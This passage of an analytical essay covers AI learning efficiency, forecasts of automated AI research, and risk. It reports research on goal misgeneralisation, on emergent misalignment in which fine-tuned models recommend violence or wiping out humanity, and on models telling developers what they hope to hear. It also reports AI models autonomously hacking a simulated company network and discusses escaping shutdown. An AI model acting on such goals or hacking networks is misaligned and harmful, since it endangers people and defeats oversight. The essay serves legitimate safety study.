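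Forethought replies that people confuse a trained network with the algorithm that trained it. A network trained to play chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can master both games. Researchers invented the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and controlling robots. Evolution shaped human learning for hunting on the savanna, yet people use it to study string theory. Forethought therefore expects a good learning algorithm developed by AI to work on tasks very different from those used to develop it.

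AlphaZero and the transformer are weaker examples than they look, because both learn from huge amounts of data. They show that inefficient algorithms can work in many fields where data is plentiful. Learning from little data depends much more on having a suitable prior, and by the no-free-lunch theorem no prior suits every problem. EMPA learned games made of coloured blocks about as efficiently as people did, but only because its assumptions matched those games. An algorithm that AI had perfected on software could similarly contain assumptions that are wrong for working in a kitchen or dealing with customers.

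Human learning is Forethought's best example, since it is both efficient and general. But it evolved in the physical and social world and later turned out to work for mathematics. An algorithm developed in a data centre would have to generalise in the opposite direction, from clean digital tasks to the physical and social world. Robots that use transformers are a partial precedent, though they remain far less capable than language models are with text.

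Forethought's practical answer is that a company could develop an algorithm on mathematics and programming, then test how well it learns a computer game, specialised accounting software or an old government computer system. The company could keep only the changes that help with all of these, and also try the algorithm on a few real jobs. Evolution involved no such test. This procedure would catch many of the faulty assumptions, so Reed is too quick to conclude that researchers in a data centre could not compare learning algorithms. However, it also partly supports his point, because the trials on real jobs mean that the data centre is not isolated.

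Even an excellent algorithm would then need data about each job. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras, they would produce about 300 years of experience in four months. Jobs that only one person does would take longer, since the AI would have to learn by following that person around. Many companies would also refuse to share their data for fear of helping competitors. Forethought thinks AI companies could persuade them by paying enough or by promising each one an AI that nobody else could use, and that firms in competitive industries could not refuse for long. It guesses that AI could do most of the work in such industries within a year of the explosion.

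That year is the most speculative part of the argument. Recordings would show what people did but not what would have happened if they had acted differently, and AI can only learn that by acting and waiting for the results. This takes weeks in a restaurant, but a decision about a bridge or a school may take years to show its effects. Reed's argument is therefore stronger for work with slow feedback, and Forethought's for work on a computer.

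### How much AI already speeds up AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it does not show that Claude did the work as well as a person would. Even so, the estimate is hard to reconcile with the claim that a system that learns inefficiently cannot do research.

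METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure AI's effect on the company's progress. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their estimate that the company's scores on a combined index of capability tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration.

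The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowered the figure to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot check much of the reasoning, although METR was free to publish its main conclusions.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares METR's findings with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which the company would meet if AI were plausibly making overall progress twice as fast as its best earlier sustained rate. Anthropic had said it might meet this threshold imminently, but Cotra thinks it already has. She adds that simply extending the acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year, but calls this extrapolation naive. METR's *Review of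 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

These findings favour Forethought's view over the sceptics'. AI has begun to speed up AI research while still learning much less efficiently than people. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. But the findings fit Reed's view equally well. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, in a field where AI companies have all the data they could want. Reed predicted rapid progress on such tests and doubted that it would carry over to other work.

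The speed-up at some AI companies is almost no evidence for or against Byrnes's view that an algorithm could learn like a brain on a gaming GPU. Those companies depend on enormous data centres, and nobody has published such an algorithm. If one exists, however, automated researchers might find it sooner than people would.

### A forecast for 2027

METR's report immediately led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to shorten its forecasts. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported forecasts only slightly shorter than before. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have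 the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest in the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

They began by working out how much of the acceleration was due to AI. If it is responsible for 80% of the extra speed, METR's main estimate implies that AI makes progress

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

times as fast. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a figure this high by November. They then used several methods to estimate when AI would reach the level of a superhuman researcher.

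| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI automates at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

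The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent. METR's report was the largest influence on the forecast, and several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic alone. The same calculation gives a speed-up of 1.3 instead of 1.7 if it uses the 1.4 that METR found when it included other companies' models. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors, but think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Their forecast moved a long way in three months and could move again, and they had not yet worked out why their earlier model was so wrong.

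The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This goes well beyond automating AI research, because AI would have to become excellent within months in fields for which companies now have little data. Forethought's argument makes that conceivable, at least for work on a computer. If Reed is right, AI could surpass human AI researchers when the group expects and still take years to surpass experts in other fields.

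## What concept learning means for risk

The forecasts for 2027 may be wrong, and AI may continue to learn much less efficiently than people for many years. The last step of the argument from concepts to risk is that the most serious dangers would then be remote, because a system with limited capability cannot do much harm.

### The case for reassurance

A system that cannot adapt to new situations should be easy to outwit and correct. For example, people who have learned one strange strategy can beat the Go program KataGo repeatedly. People who wanted to stop a system like this could cut its power, change their passwords, give it false information or do something that no training text describes. If the system needed thousands of attempts to learn a response to each of these actions, it would lose, because it could not practise a conflict with its owners that many times.

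Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, thinks that current models are too basic to pose the dangers that worry governments. He lists 17 things that people supply to a language model, including its training data, its number of layers and the problems it works on. He lists only one thing that the machine contributes, the adjustment of its parameters. He writes that models this dependent on people "cannot be autonomous, cannot escape control, and cannot be generally intelligent". He expects danger to come from stupid machines and credulous people instead.

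In 2023, a judge fined two New York lawyers for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. This kind of harm grows as people hand over more work to AI, so it gives little reason to think that limited AI is safe.

Some of Roitblat's evidence is now out of date. He argued that models cannot solve insight problems whose answers nobody has published. His example is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares of a chessboard with two opposite corners missing. Trying every arrangement would take a very long time, but the answer is obvious once you notice that each domino covers one square of each colour. The missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes cannot cover them. ChatGPT did something very similar in 2026 when it solved a 60-year-old problem with a formula that no one had thought to apply to it.

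A system that depends on people can still escape their control, because it may need them to build it but not once it is running. In 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a small program that copied itself from one computer to another. He had designed all of it and it could not learn, but it spread much faster than he intended and crippled thousands of machines.

### Breaking into a network

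Current AI can attack computers far more flexibly than Morris's program did. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's models tried, without human help, to take over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In April, the best result on the institute's tests had been a successful attack on a small, weakly defended network.

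Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

According to the institute, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its earlier networks. This may be learning on the spot, in which case current AI adapts better than the argument allows. Or the models may have mostly recombined knowledge of computer security from their training. In that case, a system can break into a well-protected network, and do the same damage to a real company, without learning the way people do.

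The test has important limits. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so ordinary users could not expect the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching. The missing security team matters most here because the case for reassurance rests on the claim that people can outwit AI by changing the situation, and nobody in this test tried to.

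A good security team might have stopped the models, but many organisations don't have one. At $168 for a typical run, an attacker could try a hundred networks for about $17,000 and would need only some of them to be poorly defended. A criminal directing the model can also supply whatever adaptability it lacks. So the result is strong evidence against the idea that misuse becomes dangerous only when AI learns like a person. It is weaker evidence about whether an AI system could hold out against people trying to shut it down.

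### A capable agent with the wrong goal

Poor concepts can also make a system dangerous without making it incompetent. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this happens in CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the program still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

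They call this goal misgeneralisation. It occurs when a program keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its reward stood for. The reward in CoinRun was correct and the program had plenty of practice. The trouble was that "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level. In terms of Bayes' rule, both hypotheses had the same likelihood, so

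P(get the coin | levels) / P(go right | levels) = P(get the coin) / P(go right)

More levels of the same kind could not change this ratio. Only the prior could favour one goal, and the program's prior apparently favoured going right. Langosco and colleagues found similar results in other games.

| During training | During the test | What the program did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
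| Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Reward for opening chests, with keys scarce | Keys plentiful, chests scarce | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The yellow gem case is a gavagai problem. Nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered, so neither choice is strictly a mistake. The keys case is a little different because collecting keys was a useful step towards the reward, and the program came to treat that step as a goal in itself.

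A program that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate alone can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later experiment, the trained program got the coin in 59.13% of levels where it was placed at random, while a baseline program got it in 55.50%. The small difference could mean only that the trained program was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to make a program seek it anywhere. In the maze, the program kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. In every case, the researchers also had to know which two goals they needed to tell apart.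 They could move the coin because they had thought of "go right" as an alternative.

The researchers might easily have missed a third goal, which was to reach the wall at the end of the level. The program had one part that chose its moves and another that estimated how well it was doing. The second part gave the highest value to positions beside that wall, where the coin had always been. When the researchers made the wall passable, the program ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The part that chose moves had learned to go right instead of to the coin, while the other part had learned to value being beside the wall.

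A program that merely loses its abilities in a new situation can at worst cause an accident. Langosco and colleagues point out that a capable program with the wrong goal can use all its skill to bring about bad results. This matters for the case for reassurance, which assumes that a system with faulty concepts will be clumsy in unfamiliar situations. The CoinRun program was wrong only about what it was supposed to achieve. But it was a tiny program in a harmless game, so it shows how the failure works but not how often it happens in large models.

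### Whether a model's idea of harm matches ours

Developers train language models to be honest and to avoid harm, and they check the results on examples that people can judge. Two different ideas of honesty may fit all of these examples. One is saying what is true, and the other is saying what the person checking the answer will believe. They lead to the same answers when the checker knows the subject, but differ when the model knows more than the checker, which is when its honesty would be most valuable.

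Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested a similar distinction between what is true and what sounds true. They gave models some obvious statements with correct labels, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The models then had to judge surprising statements, such as the true one that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. The researchers repeated the test on versions of the same model saved at different points in pretraining. From one version to the next, the models switched back and forth between tracking what is true and what sounds true, rather than steadily improving.

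Another of their tests shows how abrupt these changes can be. The model sees three additions or subtractions whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, and then has to calculate 68 − 60. A model that follows the pattern answers 4 instead of 8. After 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, a model with 32 billion parameters answered 81% of such questions correctly. It answered none correctly after 2.19 trillion tokens and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary tests were steady throughout.

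These models were fresh from pretraining and had to answer without reasoning first, so a finished reasoning model might pass easily. But the differences can survive later training. The researchers gave two versions saved during pretraining the same safety training, then tried to get harmful answers by writing the start of each answer for them. The version saved after 4.5 trillion tokens resisted 53% of the time, and the one saved after 4.9 trillion resisted only 21% of the time.

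A small mismatch becomes more serious when a system searches through many options. Suppose a model judges correctly whether a plan is harmful 99.9% of the time. If it considers 10,000 plans, it will misjudge about ten. Some of these may be harmful plans that it judges safe, and they may achieve its goal better than any safe plan, since avoiding harm usually makes a plan less effective. In that case the model will pick one of them, even though it judges almost all plans correctly.

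A safety test, like the exams in the work on potemkin understanding, may not detect misunderstandings that its designers did not expect. People also disagree about what counts as harm, so the designers have to choose whose idea of it to use.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Some researchers think such mismatches will be rarer than feared. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth developed from about 2020, holds that very different learners tend to converge on the same concepts because of how the world is structured. For example, a litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, but their individual movements have almost no effect across the room. The air's effects there depend on a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure. These numbers are useful to any learner that has to predict how air behaves without tracking every molecule. Wentworth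 suggests that most everyday concepts, such as trees and cars, are also summaries of this kind.

Wentworth and David Lorell have given part of this idea a mathematical form. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a summary Λ. They call Λ a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions, at least approximately:

- Once Λ is known, neither part gives further information about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
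- Either part is enough by itself to work out Λ.

The bias of a bent coin is an example. Let X₁ be 500 flips and X₂ another 500. Someone who knows that the coin lands heads 60% of the time learns nothing more about X₂ from seeing X₁. Either set alone is enough to estimate the bias to within a few percentage points.

Another learner might predict the flips equally well using a different summary, M, that also satisfies the first condition. M must then contain Λ. Each part determines Λ by itself, so the two parts always give the same value for it. But the parts are independent once M is known, so they can always give the same value only if M already fixes it. Wentworth and Lorell show that a version of this result still holds when the conditions are only roughly true.

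The theorem applies to concepts that are natural latents, but it doesn't show that any particular human concept is one. Showing that requires experiments, and some results are encouraging. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses largely the same internal features for smallness in English, French and Chinese. When an image model represents two pictures as similar, a language model has some tendency to represent their captions as similar too. Chris Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that several separately trained image networks developed similar detectors for curves. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues used probes on AlphaZero, which had learned chess entirely from its own games, and found information about many concepts that human players use, such as threats and the value of each side's pieces.

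The AlphaZero result is particularly useful because the program learned without any human games. Language models learn from human writing, so their concepts might resemble ours because the models copied them from us, whether or not the structure of the world leads learners to those concepts.

KataGo, a very similar kind of program, is a counterexample, because the concept of a safe group it learned fails for groups that form a ring. Image programs rely on patterns that people do not notice, and language models poorly match people's judgments of what is typical. In a 2023 review of Wentworth's work, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner complained that few experiments had tested the hypothesis.

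The hypothesis is also easier to believe about temperature than about harm, because temperature affects every thermometer, whoever built it, while harm depends on what people and animals care about. A supporter can reply that people are part of the world, so a system that wants to predict them must learn what they care about. That is plausible, and a model trained on human writing surely learns a lot about it. But predicting people requires a concept of what they call harmful, which differs from what is harmful whenever they are mistaken. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that an advanced AI would not build its thoughts from human concepts at all. The evidence from current models does not support a view that extreme, though he was writing about much more capable systems.

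### Training on insecure code

Sometimes a model learns too general a lesson. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant writes code with a security flaw. The examples did not mention ethics or anything else outside programming. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It recommended violence as a way to make money and advocated wiping out humanity. The researchers named this emergent misalignment.

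Betley and colleagues found that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions they had selected, and 6% on a wider set of 48 questions they had chosen in advance, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). They also trained a model on the same kind of code, but with requests explaining that it was for a security course. That model mostly behaved normally, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

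OpenAI soon extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects, but not after training on good advice about the same subjects. When someone needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme. Advice with subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than obviously absurd advice.

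Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward contains much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model already had some representation of bad behaviour that was easy to strengthen.

Other experiments have produced changes that have little to do with malice. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes several. A model that learned to give 19th-century names for birds began to behave in general as if it were living in that century. Models trained on insecure code could say that their code was insecure, although no training example stated this. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that even training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune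 recorder solos, can cause emergent misalignment.

Training can also change a model in ways unrelated to what the examples are about. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues had a model that preferred owls write lists of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model also came to prefer owls. The preference generally did not transfer when the two models started from different weights, so the numbers did not carry a meaning that any good learner could have picked up. The effect therefore probably has nothing to do with concepts.

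### Why the lesson spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to find which of 2.1 million features became more active after the harmful training. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment, which they call the toxic persona, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Turning it up in the original model produced misaligned answers, and turning it down in the misaligned models reduced them.

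They argue that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, because the text contains many kinds of author. When the training examples contain insecure code or bad advice, strengthening a villain character makes such outputs more likely and so reduces the error. But it also makes the model behave badly in other ways, as a villain would. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. They searched a million web documents for text that might explain these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature caused misalignment rates of up to 62%.

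Nadaf tested whether this structure exists before the harmful training. He had a 14-billion-parameter model read the same responses twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. He used the difference in the model's activity between the two readings to find a set of directions for the speaker's character, which overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects. When he removed these directions throughout the harmful training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the character directions to the original model, without any harmful training, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

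This seems to strongly support the persona explanation, but removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. The behaviour may therefore have failed to spread only because the model never learned it. Nadaf also did not reproduce the effect of intention in the model's answers. Training on insecure code led to 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers, and training on the same code presented as educational led to 4.5–8.0%.

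Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each test question was to the harmful training examples. The closer a question was, the worse the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. When they instead told a model to play an evil character, its malice did not depend on distance, so the training must do something other than switch the model into an evil character. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activity before the training predicts where misalignment will appear.

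They also found that examples written as code caused, on average, only about half as much misalignment as examples with the same content written as advice. The direction for misalignment extracted from a model trained on bad medical advice closely resembles the one from a model trained on bad financial advice (0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1), but has almost nothing in common with the one from a model trained on insecure code (−0.04). This is good evidence against a single mechanism behind all misalignment. The correlation of −0.73 is less impressive than it looks, because Li and colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions and reported the network layer that gave the best result.

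The two explanations may be partly compatible. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a behaviour spreads less when its training context is further from the model's default character, so both character and distance could matter. But researchers have tested their explanations on different models and data, and Domingues and colleagues consider the cause an open question. In their comparison of eight models and 13 sets of training data, models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways.

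*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect is also highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. When Wen and colleagues gave the same insecure-code training to versions of one model from different points in pretraining, some became more misaligned and others slightly safer.

### What this says about general concepts

Training the language model on insecure code also changed its answers about money and politics, which means that the model uses some of the same internal machinery for all three. That machinery is much more general than programming, whether it represents a villain, a careless adviser or a looser kind of similarity. If the model were only a curve that works near the data it was fitted to, as Chollet describes, the training should have changed how it writes code and little else. A claim that models form no general concepts cannot explain the wider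 change.

Li and colleagues' results give Chollet only weak support. Misalignment that fades with distance is a kind of local generalisation, but the distance here is inside the model, where a request for investment tips can be close to a request for medical advice. A model already needs abstraction to get from words to that arrangement. The results are better evidence against the idea that these models have a tidy concept of evil, because a concept that loses half its influence when the same content appears as code is less stable than a person's.

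The harmful training used thousands of examples, and the concepts it strengthened seem to come from pretraining on trillions of tokens, so the experiments are not evidence that models can form such concepts from a few examples. The results are consistent with a model that needs a lot of data to learn broad concepts, and whose developers cannot always tell which of those concepts further training will strengthen.

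### If AI learned concepts better

An AI that formed concepts as people do might be easier to teach good values. A few well-chosen examples could convey what honesty is, and the lesson would carry over to situations that its developers had not imagined. Research on emergent misalignment offers a hint of this, because models can also generalise broadly from good examples. Wang and colleagues reported that 120 examples of secure code undid nearly all of the misalignment that insecure code had caused, and that correct health advice worked almost as well. *An Emergent Mirage* found that a similarly rapid recovery in its own experiments was largely an artefact of the length of the training answers, so the hint is weak. Developers may also learn to control how far a lesson spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* describes a method that preserves a model's default behaviour during reinforcement learning.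 The method reduced cheating without reducing the gains in accuracy.

But a system can understand a value without acting on it, just as a fraudster can know what honesty is and still deceive people. Better concepts would help a system that was trying to do what its developers wanted, because it would misunderstand them less often. They would not by themselves give a system that aim, and they could make a system with other aims better at telling its developers what they hoped to hear.

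The same improvement would remove a limit on what AI can do. A system that learned from a few examples could learn jobs that have no training data, and adapt when people changed their passwords or tried a new way to stop it. The case for reassurance would no longer apply. Byrnes expects sudden progress if somebody discovers how the brain learns, and even Roitblat, who doubts that current models are dangerous, writes that after the missing insights it may be "only a small step to general intelligence". He also argues that no benchmark can show how close researchers are to that point. If he is right about both, people who rely on AI's limits for safety may get little warning before those limits disappear.
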